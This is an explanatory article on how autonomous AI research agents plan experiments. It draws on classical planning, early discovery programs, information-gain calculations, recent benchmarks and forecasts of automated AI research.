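# Research planning in autonomous research agents: why it matters for automating science and how well AI does it

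## What a research plan is and what a research agent does with it

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that carries a study from a question to a reported result with little human help. It is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tools and a control program let the model search the literature, write code, run experiments and write up the results over many steps. Research planning means turning a question into hypotheses, choosing experiments that can distinguish between them, and revising the hypotheses and experiments as results come in. Much of the work on research agents concerns AI research, because experiments in that field are usually computer programs that an agent can run without a laboratory.

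### Model, tools and harness

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. It describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and a loop in which to act. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what this program controls, including what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. The phrase "harness engineering" entered circulation only in February 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

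This directly affects planning because a model retains nothing from one call to the next except the text that the harness includes in the next call. If the harness leaves out last week's failed experiments, the agent cannot take them into account when it chooses the next one.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a director agent hands work to more specialised agents. A web-search agent looks up single facts, a deep-research agent returns a structured report with sources, and a coding agent writes and runs programs in an isolated working directory. Before a run, the system can also condense the relevant literature into one background report to help form hypotheses. In the experiments, the director used the deep-research agent in only one trial.

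### One run, from question to report

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a research agent as a system that takes a question, such as how one setting of a training procedure affects a model of a certain size, and produces a complete report with methods, experiments and conclusions. To do this, the agent has to search the literature, form testable hypotheses, design experiments with proper controls, run code, analyse the data and write the report. It also has to notice when an experiment has failed and retry it with changed settings.

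The order of steps varies. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on 100 research tasks, instructs the agent to commit to a falsifiable hypothesis at the start. The agent then checks what others have established, runs computations, decides whether they support or refute the hypothesis, writes a paper and rereads it as a sceptical reviewer would. Committing early matters because an agent that writes its hypothesis after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits them.

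Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, recorded a real run in unusual detail. They asked a single agent to improve an image-recognition network of an unfamiliar design, and let it work for about ten weeks. Each pass through its loop went as follows:

1. The agent read its research log and, from the second phase of the run, could also search the literature.
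2. It proposed a hypothesis that changed one thing, with a written reason, and edited the code accordingly.
3. It logged the planned change and its budget, submitted one training job to a shared computing cluster and stopped. The harness woke it when the job had finished.
4. It extracted the main score from the output and added the result to the log with a short interpretation.
5. If the score beat the best so far, the change stayed. Otherwise the agent reverted it and started again.

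The agent tested roughly a hundred hypotheses this way and used about 2,400 hours of processor time. It chose every hypothesis, wrote the code and interpreted the results. People wrote the initial brief and also stepped in during the run, which led to some of the largest changes of direction. They gave the agent access to literature, moved it to harder datasets and, when progress stalled, told it to favour structural changes over adjusting settings.

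### Ideas, plans, experiments and re-planning

Discussions of research agents often don't distinguish between four activities: having an idea, turning it into a research plan, designing a single experiment, and re-planning when results arrive. Systems such as The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that goes from idea to finished paper, perform all four in one pipeline, so it is hard to tell which one went wrong. An invented example helps to show the differences.

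A team has a language model that answers questions well about short documents but badly about long ones. The team suspects that the cause is either length itself or distracting text (passages that resemble the answer but are wrong), which is more common in long documents.

Having the idea means noticing the drop and thinking of these two explanations. A research plan is a written proposal that sets out which hypotheses a study will test, by what methods and experiments, and how the researchers will judge the results. A poor plan would be to collect more documents, plot accuracy against length, then train the model further on long documents and see whether it improves. This plan would not reveal the cause of the drop, even though it sounds sensible and a team could carry it out in a week. In ordinary documents, length and distracting text increase together, so both explanations predict the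 same falling curve, and extra training might help whichever of them is true.

A better plan separates the two possible causes. The team takes 400 questions and prepares four versions of the document for each: short and clean, short with distracting passages, long with neutral filler, and long with both filler and distracting passages. The question, the passage containing the answer, and that passage's relative position stay the same. Before running anything, the team decides that a drop of ten percentage points from the short, clean version will count as real, and writes down what it will do next for each possible result.

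| Where accuracy falls | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Long with filler, but not short with distractors | Length is the cause | Increase length in steps; move the answer around the document |
| Short with distractors, but not long with filler | Distracting text is the cause | Vary how many distractors there are and how closely they resemble the answer; try a filter that removes them |
| Both of these | Each contributes | Compare the two drops and pursue the larger |
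| Only the version with filler and distractors together | The two act in combination | Hold length fixed and add distractors gradually |
| Nowhere | Neither suspect explains the drop | Go back to the original documents and check whether the long ones came with harder questions |

Experimental design is the choice of what to vary, measure and compare so that the result bears on a hypothesis. Here, it includes choosing the four versions and what to hold constant across them. The design can fail even when the plan is good, for example if the "neutral" filler contains misleading passages that spoil the comparison. The two plans can also be compared by expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty among hypotheses.

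Re-planning means changing hypotheses, experiments or priorities during a study because of its results so far. The table sets out some of these changes in advance, but only for results the team foresaw. Suppose accuracy falls when the filler comes from legal texts but not when it comes from novels. No row covers this result, so a person or an agent has to work out what it means and whether it is worth pursuing.

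### A document or a way of steering

The word "planning" therefore covers both a document and a continuing activity, and studies of research agents measure one or the other. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) defines research planning as the step from an idea to a concrete, testable plan, and grades the written plan before anyone has run an experiment. In the ten-week run, the agent had a human-written brief but never had to produce a plan for the whole study. Its planning consisted of a hundred successive choices about what to try next.

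In those choices, the agent preferred small, safe changes. Safdar and Saadeldin trace most of this preference to the rule that kept a change only if it improved the score at once. This is a form of greedy hill-climbing, a search method that can get stuck on a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. The rule rejects an idea that needs two changes if the first temporarily lowers the score. The evidence comes from one agent on one problem with no comparison run, so it cannot settle how much of the caution came from the rule and how much from the model. But it does show that the harness can partly steer the research, which a test of written plans would not detect.

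An agent can also write an excellent plan and then keep pursuing a refuted hypothesis for three weeks. Designs for automated scientists tend to divide planning among several components. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which one module writes the research proposal, another refines experimental designs as results arrive, and a third revises hypotheses and methods in response to feedback. Scoring the proposal module would not test the other two.

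### How this differs from classical AI planning

Computer scientists have worked on automated planning since the 1960s, in a much tidier setting than research. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) defines that setting with five components: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states S_G, a set of actions A, and a transition function δ. If an action a is possible in a state s, δ(s, a) is the single state that results. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in S_G.

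In their example, a person is indoors without keys, behind a locked door, and should end up outside with the keys. Three yes-or-no facts describe the situation, so there are 2³ = 8 states. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. A program can verify this plan before anyone carries it out by applying δ once for each action, confirming that each action is possible when its turn comes, and checking whether the final state is in S_G.

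Classical planning can still be very hard. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, there are 45 million possible versions of the action of loading a container onto a truck. The difficulty lies in the search, because the planner is given the starting state, the available actions, the effects of each action and the goal.

A researcher lacks most of this. The experiment is needed because nobody knows beforehand which row of the long-document table will come true. Uncertainty is only part of the difference, though. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that the classical assumptions leave no consistent way to model uncertain effects. Planning researchers have since built methods for actions with several possible outcomes and for states that the planner can only partly observe, but those methods still need a list of the possible states and a definition of the goal.

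In research the list may be incomplete, since nobody may have thought of the true explanation. The goal can also change. If accuracy falls in none of the four versions, the team's question changes from why long documents are hard to whether its original test was fair. Research also has no equivalent of checking that the last state lies in S_G. Huang and colleagues point out that several plans for the same idea can be equally sound. The outcome of a study is also a weak guide to the quality of its plan, because a well-designed experiment can produce an uninteresting result and a careless one can succeed by chance.

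### How researchers grade and train planning

Without an automatic check, researchers use substitutes. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually answered yes or no, for grading a plan or a paper. For the long-document study, one criterion might be "Does the plan vary length while holding distracting text constant?" Expert graders are slow and expensive, so the grader is often a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Rubrics and model judges assess a plan as written. Execution feedback is the information gained from running an experiment, and it can expose faults that no reader of the plan would spot.

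An ablation is a test that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. For example, researchers can run an agent with and without its planning component and compare the results.

Two training methods come up often in work on planning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further to imitate example answers, such as the plans behind published papers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the source of the scores, which for research plans is often a model that grades them against a rubric.

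In a metric-guided task, the agent can measure its progress with a number. An open-ended task has no such measure, so someone must judge the worth of the result. Both kinds of task can concern the same subject. "Raise the model's accuracy on long documents" is metric-guided, and an agent can improve accuracy by trying many things and keeping what works. "Find out why accuracy falls" is open-ended because the agent can still measure accuracy, but no score shows whether its explanation is right. Trial and error can make up for weak planning far more easily in the first task than in the second.

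### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now do a good deal of well-specified research work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), are more uneven. Agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). This is consistent with the September announcement, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail about half of the shorter ones.

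The nonprofit evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are improving rapidly at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

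METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. This is much closer to research planning, because the model has to decide what is worth measuring and how. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the review *Autonomous scientific discovery* (December 4, 2026), Guo, Di and colleagues expect a similar division of labour to last, with AI systems exploring and executing at scale while people frame the problems and answer for the conclusions.

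## Why planning is held to be a prerequisite for autonomous science

Researchers wrote programs that plan experiments decades before language models existed. The stronger claim that an AI system cannot do science on its own until it plans well is recent. Its supporters have mostly argued for it rather than tested it.

### A program that planned gene cloning

*Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) treated the design of a genetics experiment as a planning problem much like the classical kind. Its program, MOLGEN, came from a Stanford project and planned experiments that splice a gene into bacteria so that they manufacture a protein. The program's knowledge base described 74 kinds of laboratory object and 13 laboratory operations. The worked example was the rat-insulin problem, which geneticists had solved in 1977.

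MOLGEN started with a rough two-step plan: join the insulin gene to a vector (a piece of DNA that carries genes into a cell), then put the vector into a bacterium. It left the choice of vector and bacterium open, recording only that the two had to be compatible. A simulation of the second step predicted that some bacteria would fail to take up the vector, so MOLGEN added a step to kill those with an antibiotic. The bacteria that did carry the vector had to survive the antibiotic. Resistance from the bacterium itself would have protected both groups, and the insulin gene gives none, so the resistance had to come from the original vector. MOLGEN could therefore rule out any vector that lacked a suitable resistance gene before it had chosen an antibiotic.

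Stefik calls this method constraint posting. The twelve requirements cut the possible combinations of materials from 3,456 to four, including the one the geneticists had used.

Stefik acknowledges that MOLGEN was built to test ideas about design and that its knowledge was too narrow to help working geneticists. It only simulated laboratory steps, so it had no real results to learn from. Its goal was to make something rather than to find something out, so it had no hypothesis to test. A person had supplied both the goal and the list of possible actions.

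The companion paper, Stefik's *Planning and Meta-Planning* (1981), comes closer to the modern claim. Stefik writes that choosing what to do next is "often the hardest part of resource-limited problem solving". MOLGEN therefore had a separate layer of control for such choices. This layer could focus on one part of the plan, postpone a decision, or make or undo a guess. But the remark is about problem solving in general, and the project's long-term aim was to assist geneticists rather than replace them.

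### "Crucial" and "decisive"

By 2025 the language was stronger, with Huang and colleagues calling research planning crucial because it "directly affects downstream execution quality". Their benchmark evaluates only the written plan, not its execution, so they assume this effect rather than demonstrate it.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) call the ability to generate a research plan "a crucial feature" of AI systems that assist scientists. They argue that testing a plan by running experiments is slow and expensive, and that most science does not fit into a simulated environment where a model could practise. They add that designing a rigorous study is often the main intellectual challenge in new areas. They also point to scientific apprenticeship, in which advisers criticise a plan before anyone carries it out. Their evidence is that experts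 and model judges prefer the plans of a specially trained model, which does not establish that those plans lead to better findings.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for research planning, calling it "the decisive capability of AI scientists". It also says that the quality of a plan "bounds what the system can ultimately achieve". For this second claim it cites Goel and colleagues, who argued that plans are important but did not measure such a bound.

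All three groups were introducing a benchmark or a training method for research plans, so they had an interest in the subject being important. They may still be right, but the claim currently depends on three main arguments.

### A flawed plan limits what good execution can achieve

In the long-document study, a team following the poorer plan can write flawless code, collect perfect data and still not learn why accuracy drops. Similarly, when MOLGEN missed a necessary requirement, it could propose experiments that would not work in the laboratory, as Stefik notes, and a more careful technician would not have helped.

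This shows that adequate planning is necessary, but not that it is decisive. Bad execution also limits a study, since a bug that lets test questions leak into the training data will ruin even the best design. By the same reasoning, one could call programming the decisive ability. It is more useful to ask which of a given agent's abilities is currently weakest. Answering that requires experiments that vary the quality of the plan while holding execution fixed, and others that vary execution while holding the plan fixed.

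The argument also assumes that nobody changes the plan. An agent that notices halfway through that longer documents also contain more distracting text can prepare the four versions of each document then, losing some days of work but not the whole study. So the argument supports re-planning more strongly than it supports a perfect initial plan. Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week run fits this reading, since some of its largest changes of direction came from people rather than the agent.

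### Small errors multiply

Suppose a study requires twenty decisions and each has a 95% chance of being right. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that a single wrong decision spoils the result. The chance that the whole study comes out right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% per decision, and the chance rises to 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60. To get to 90%, it would have to catch about nine errors in ten.

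The assumptions are pessimistic, because research errors often share a cause, as when an agent misunderstands the question and then gets several decisions wrong in a row. At the same 5% error rate, this clustering raises the chance of an error-free study, up to 95% in the extreme case where all twenty decisions are right or wrong together. Many mistakes are also harmless, such as picking the slightly worse of two usable datasets.

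Models can also get long chains of decisions right in some settings. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave planning puzzles to several models and checked every answer with a program. Several of the correct plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being right, a model would produce a correct 200-step plan about once in 28,500 attempts.

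In a puzzle, the rules determine what each step does, so a model can work through the consequences and correct itself before it answers. Research offers fewer such chances, because a badly chosen comparison usually produces a plausible number rather than an error message.

The calculation therefore supports catching errors as much as avoiding them. Planning can help by scheduling checks early. Stefik tracked how the parts of a plan affect each other partly because conflicts discovered late can take a lot of difficult work to fix. In the long-document study, spending ten minutes reading a sample of the "neutral" filler could save the team from running all four conditions on flawed material.

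### Experiments cost time and money

Choosing the right experiment matters a lot when each one takes a month. Trying MOLGEN's 3,456 combinations one after another would take 288 years. A trained geneticist rules out most of them before starting any experiment, and the argument is that an autonomous agent needs the same ability.

The saving depends on whether the agent can tell good experiments from bad ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a closely related skill in AI safety research, where, they note, a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time. They had a model write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept only scores given with strong confidence and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. Models then had to pick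 the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

The best model, Fable 5, picked the proposal that researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the models were hard to distinguish statistically from chance. An agent that chooses with this accuracy will not save many months of laboratory work. However, the benchmark measures agreement with researchers' opinions, not whether a proposal would have succeeded, so a model could in principle disagree with the researchers and be right.

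Planning also takes time. When a test takes five minutes, an hour spent choosing which one to run is long enough to run twelve.

### Where checking is cheap, search can replace foresight

The strongest objection to the prerequisite claim starts from those twelve tests. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps a collection of programs and has language models propose changes to them. It scores each new version automatically and builds on the best, so it does not need to know in advance which change will work. Goel and colleagues argue that planning is important, but they also credit breakthroughs to this general approach of giving a model a well-defined objective and letting it make "countless trials". Zitnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that, in mathematics and program search, methods that generate and score huge numbers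 of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades.

The machine-checked mathematics of 2026 has the same advantage. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, verify every step of a formal proof, so an agent can fail a thousand times and still prove the theorem if its next attempt passes.

If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per trial and 300 trials, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Whether 300 trials are practical depends on how long each one takes.

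| Chance of success per trial | Trials needed for a 95% chance | Total time at five minutes each | Total time at one month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 days | 250 years |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 25 years |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 5 | 25 minutes | 5 months |

Even very poor foresight is good enough for programs that run in five minutes, but it is useless for month-long experiments that have to run one after another. Much of AI research lies somewhere between. The ten-week run completed about a hundred trials, so 300 would have taken around thirty weeks. On this view, scientists formed the habit of planning because their experiments were expensive, and agents will need to plan less as computing gets cheaper and more of science moves into simulation.

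The usual reply is that most science has no such check. Goel and colleagues point out that nobody can build a faithful simulator for much of medicine, and that trial and error in the real world wastes resources and raises ethical concerns. Zitnik and colleagues describe biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partially informative.

The last of these may be the most serious, because faster laboratories would not fix it. Suppose an agent runs 300 trials with a 1% success rate, and its check mistakenly passes one failure in a hundred. On average, it ends up with about three real successes and three false ones. Running more trials would produce more of both, so the agent needs a better experiment to tell them apart. Statistical comparisons on small datasets pass failures by mistake all the time, while formal proof checkers almost never do.

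The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If success requires an idea that the model never proposes, even 300 attempts will fail.

Search systems also involve more planning than the objection suggests. In the AlphaEvolve approach, people choose the problem and supply the program that scores the candidates, so they decide what counts as success before the search begins. In an open-ended study, that decision is a large part of the research plan. The chance of success per trial also depends on foresight. A random edit to a working program will usually break it, while a language model can suggest edits that are more likely to help. In the table, raising the chance from 1% to 10% reduces the number of trials needed by 270.

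Long proofs probably demand even better guesses, because a proof assistant can confirm that each completed step is valid but not that the steps are leading towards the theorem. An agent still has to choose which intermediate results are worth proving, which is planning in the ordinary sense even when nobody writes it down as a research plan. Easy checks therefore reduce how much foresight a system needs, but they don't show that it can do without foresight.

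### From planning puzzles to research

If planning matters, it would be useful to know whether a model's general planning ability carries over to research. For several years, the common view was that language models had little such ability, based largely on their results on PlanBench, a set of classical planning puzzles such as restacking blocks or delivering packages. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recounts that early studies suggested models fundamentally lacked the necessary reasoning, but that newer models quickly made this conclusion outdated.

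In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of about 97% of the tasks in four PlanBench datasets with no special method. GPT-5-mini averaged about 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 75%. These two models reached roughly 90% with the paper's method, which uses PDDL, the standard formal language for planning tasks.

PlanBench is also small by current standards. Its block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and optimal solutions of at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner in the comparison solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name. GPT-5's results depended more on the names, falling from 205 tasks solved to 152. In one type of puzzle, Gemini solved all 45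 tasks and the classical planner solved 30, but in another Gemini solved only 16 and the planner solved 31.

These results show that models can now keep track of a long chain of consequences, which removes an old reason for doubt. MOLGEN was given the goal and operations for its gene-cloning task, so the task is more like these puzzles than like most research.

Researchers are rarely given that much at the start. In the long-document study, someone has to think of distracting text as a possible cause before any planner can choose an experiment to test it.

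Any valid plan also counts as a solution to these puzzles, however inefficient it is. In block stacking, Gemini often moves every block to the table and then builds the target. That doesn't matter in a puzzle, but it would be a serious problem in a laboratory where each move took a week. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

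The limited evidence on transfer is indirect and not encouraging. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance at judging research proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. In November, Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on its general index of capabilities. Real work requires many abilities besides planning, so this result does not show that poor planning was the cause.

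### Research taste in forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters who predict when AI will automate AI research treat part of the ability to plan research as a separate quantity, which they call research taste. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* defines it as the intuition and judgement behind a researcher's open-ended decisions, and focuses on choosing experiments. According to the paper, many benchmarks measure engineering skills but few measure research taste.

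*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, presents the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding completely. In the second, it comes to match the best human researcher at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. AI research is fully automated only at the end of this second stage. The third covers how fast AI improves itself afterwards.

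The forecasters separate taste from coding because of a bottleneck. Automated coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but the experiments need computing power, and the company has a limited supply. Past a certain point, faster coding mostly makes the queue longer. Better taste gets more out of each experiment in the queue. The model expresses this as a product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

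Throughput depends on both coding labour and computing power. The model sets a median researcher's taste at 1, and the December 2025 version set the very top researchers' taste at about 3.7. Replacing median judgement with top judgement would therefore speed up progress as much as multiplying throughput by about 3.7.

The model also assumes that AI taste improves as AI systems get more capable, and that it can surpass the best humans' taste by a wide margin. Meanwhile, new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, even without better coding or more computing power. Under one forecaster's settings, this outcome had a 38% chance.

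The forecast depends heavily on research taste, which is very hard to measure. The forecasters acknowledge that only some of their parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecast also treats taste as one number, which assumes that a researcher who is good at choosing training experiments is equally good at choosing safety experiments.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not rely on superhuman research taste. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. If that is right, superhuman taste matters mainly for how fast progress becomes. However, the model projects current growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, so it assumes that the choice of experiments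 will stay good enough to sustain that growth.

In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters came to expect faster progress in AI research taste because of new evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. One forecaster raised the figure for top human taste from 3.7 to 4 and increased the assumed rate at which AI taste improves.

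Baig and colleagues published their near-chance result for the same model that month. The two findings are compatible because P-Zero's tasks have checkable answers, unlike safety proposals. In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators said it was uncertain how well taste on verifiable problems will generalise to problems that are hard to verify.

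## How choosing an experiment depends on the hypotheses considered

An experiment is useful when rival explanations predict different results. A researcher must have those explanations in mind to judge this, so choosing experiments and thinking of hypotheses depend on each other. Psychologists have studied this dependence by watching people work out how an unfamiliar machine behaves, and statisticians have a formula that quantifies it. Both lines of work help show where language models go wrong when they choose their own experiments.

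### Two searches that guide each other

Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, taught 20 adults to use a programmable toy robot, then asked them to discover what one unexplained key did. The key made the robot repeat something, which could have been the whole program, the last instruction or some other part of the program. To find out, people wrote short programs that used the key and watched where the robot went.

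Klahr and Dunbar describe this as a search in two spaces, a hypothesis space of possible explanations and an experiment space of programs a person could run. Someone who suspects that the key repeats only the last instruction has a reason to write a program with two different instructions, because the robot would end up somewhere else if the key repeated the whole program. If the robot goes where neither explanation predicts, the result suggests a new hypothesis. Klahr later described the spaces as quite distinct, each with its own knowledge and rules of thumb, so a person could search one well and the other badly.

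Participants found new hypotheses either by searching their memory or by generalising from earlier results. In a second study, participants had to think of hypotheses before they could run any experiments. Those who missed the correct rule at that stage discovered it later only by generalising from what the robot did. Experiments can therefore lead to new hypotheses as well as rule out existing ones.

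The biophysicist John Platt proposed a stricter method in his 1964 essay "Strong Inference". A researcher writes down several rival hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, runs it cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt credited the rapid progress of molecular biology to researchers who did this routinely. The four-version test of long documents follows his method, while collecting more documents and plotting the same curve does not. But the method assumes that one result can exclude a hypothesis outright, and it helps little when every hypothesis on the list is wrong.

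KEKADA, a program by Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon, could notice when it was missing something. It formed an expectation before each experiment, and when a result fell outside that expectation, it took the surprise as its next problem and chose experiments to explain it. Kulkarni and Simon (1988), in *The Processes of Scientific Discovery*, based the program on a detailed history of how Hans Krebs worked out the way the liver makes urea. Krebs had found that ornithine, an amino acid, made liver tissue produce far more urea than he expected. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, also by Kulkarni and Simon, reports that KEKADA could carry out a complex series of experiments on problems from the history of science. Those problems had known answers, but KEKADA, unlike MOLGEN, changed direction because of results.

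### Putting a number on an experiment

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit. If one of the two has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of an experiment d is then

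EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − E_y{ H[p(θ | y, d)] }

Here θ stands for the hypotheses, y for the result, and E_y for the average over possible results, weighted by their probability. The gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the experiment.

In the long-document example, suppose the team considers length and distracting text equally likely causes. One experiment is to pad short documents with neutral text. The team puts the probability that this lowers accuracy at 0.9 if length is the cause and 0.2 if distraction is. The 0.2 allows for filler that isn't as neutral as it looks. Another experiment is to repeat the original test on more documents, where the team puts the probability of a drop at 0.9 if length is the cause and 0.8 if distraction is.

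| Experiment and result | Chance of this result | Probability afterwards that length is the cause | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, accuracy drops | 55% | 82% | 0.68 bits |
| Padding, no drop | 45% | 11% | 0.50 bits |
| Repeat, accuracy drops | 85% | 53% | 1.00 bits |
| Repeat, no drop | 15% | 33% | 0.92 bits |

For padding, the average uncertainty left is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60 bits. The team started with 1 bit, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits. The expected gain from the repeat is only about 0.01 bits, because both explanations predict a drop.

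The time each experiment takes can change the choice. If padding takes two working days and the repeat takes two hours, padding gains about 0.20 bits a day and the repeat about 0.06. Padding remains the better choice until it takes about 28 times as long as the repeat. The team should also ask what it would do with the answer. If one easy fix works for both causes, finding out which is responsible has little practical value, however many bits the experiment gains.

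The probabilities in this calculation are the team's guesses, so a researcher or model with badly wrong expectations will compute the wrong gain and may pick the wrong experiment.

### When the true cause is not on the list

Suppose neither explanation is right, and the long documents had harder questions. The padding test keeps the questions the same, so accuracy holds up. From this, the team calculates an 89% probability that distracting text is the cause. Next, the team adds distracting passages to short documents. It expects accuracy to drop with probability 0.9 if distraction is the cause and 0.2 if length is. Accuracy holds up again. Two well-chosen experiments have returned the team to its starting probabilities of 50% for each explanation.

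The one warning sign is that, under each explanation, this pair of results had a probability of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, the kind of surprise KEKADA looked for. The team could have prepared for it by reserving some probability for "something else". If that option had started at 10%, with a 0.9 probability of no drop in each test, it would now be at 53%.

An incomplete list of explanations also distorts the choice of experiment. The team could ask people to rate the difficulty of a sample of questions without telling them which documents the questions came from. If only length and distraction are on the list, the expected information gain is zero, because the ratings have the same chance, say 0.1, of showing harder questions in the long documents whichever explanation is true. Suppose harder questions are added as a third explanation, all three are equally likely, and the ratings would reveal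 harder questions with probability 0.9 if that explanation is true. The rating exercise is then worth 0.48 bits. The padding test is worth 0.42 bits on the same list, if harder questions would produce a drop with probability 0.1, so the rating exercise is now the better choice.

### When the best next experiment is a poor first step

Always picking the experiment with the largest immediate gain is a greedy rule, like the one that kept only immediate improvements in the ten-week run. Picking experiments this way sometimes works perfectly. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) includes a puzzle in which an agent has five pooled tests to find the one contaminated sample among 32. The greedy choice is to test half of the remaining samples each time, which gains 1 bit per test, and five bits are just enough to identify one sample in 32.

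The rule fails when a step is useful only for what it makes possible later. Suppose the long-document team has two days. It could run the padding test on the first day and the distractor test on the second, for a total gain of about 0.61 bits. Or it could use the first day to remove misleading passages from the filler. That work provides no evidence about the cause, so its expected gain is zero and a greedy agent would never choose it. But if it changes the padding probabilities from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.95 and 0.05, running the padding test on the second day gains 0.71 bits by itself. Calibrating an instrument, building a dataset and writing a better evaluation are all steps of this kind.

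Some tasks in Lorup are designed to penalize short-sighted planning. They require eight or more answers about a single hidden system, with a shared budget too small to investigate each question from scratch. A scripted solver that tracks every explanation not yet ruled out solved 13 of 14 such tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol solved eight. Memory is part of the difficulty, because older results drop out of view and the agent has to decide what to write in a notebook. In the contaminated-sample puzzle, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 96% of the five-stage tasks, where results stayed visible, but 6% of the eight-stage tasks. The model also had a tight limit on how long it could think. Across all the harder tasks in a sample of 84, raising its effort and the limit increased its successes from 32 to 57.

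### Testing a hypothesis where it could fail

Peter Wason's 1960 experiment is a simple example of choosing tests from an incomplete list of hypotheses. He told people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to find it. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but people tended to start with something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. Testing 8-10-12 can't distinguish the two rules, because it fits both. Testing 1-2-3 would, but people have little reason to try it unless they doubt the narrow rule.

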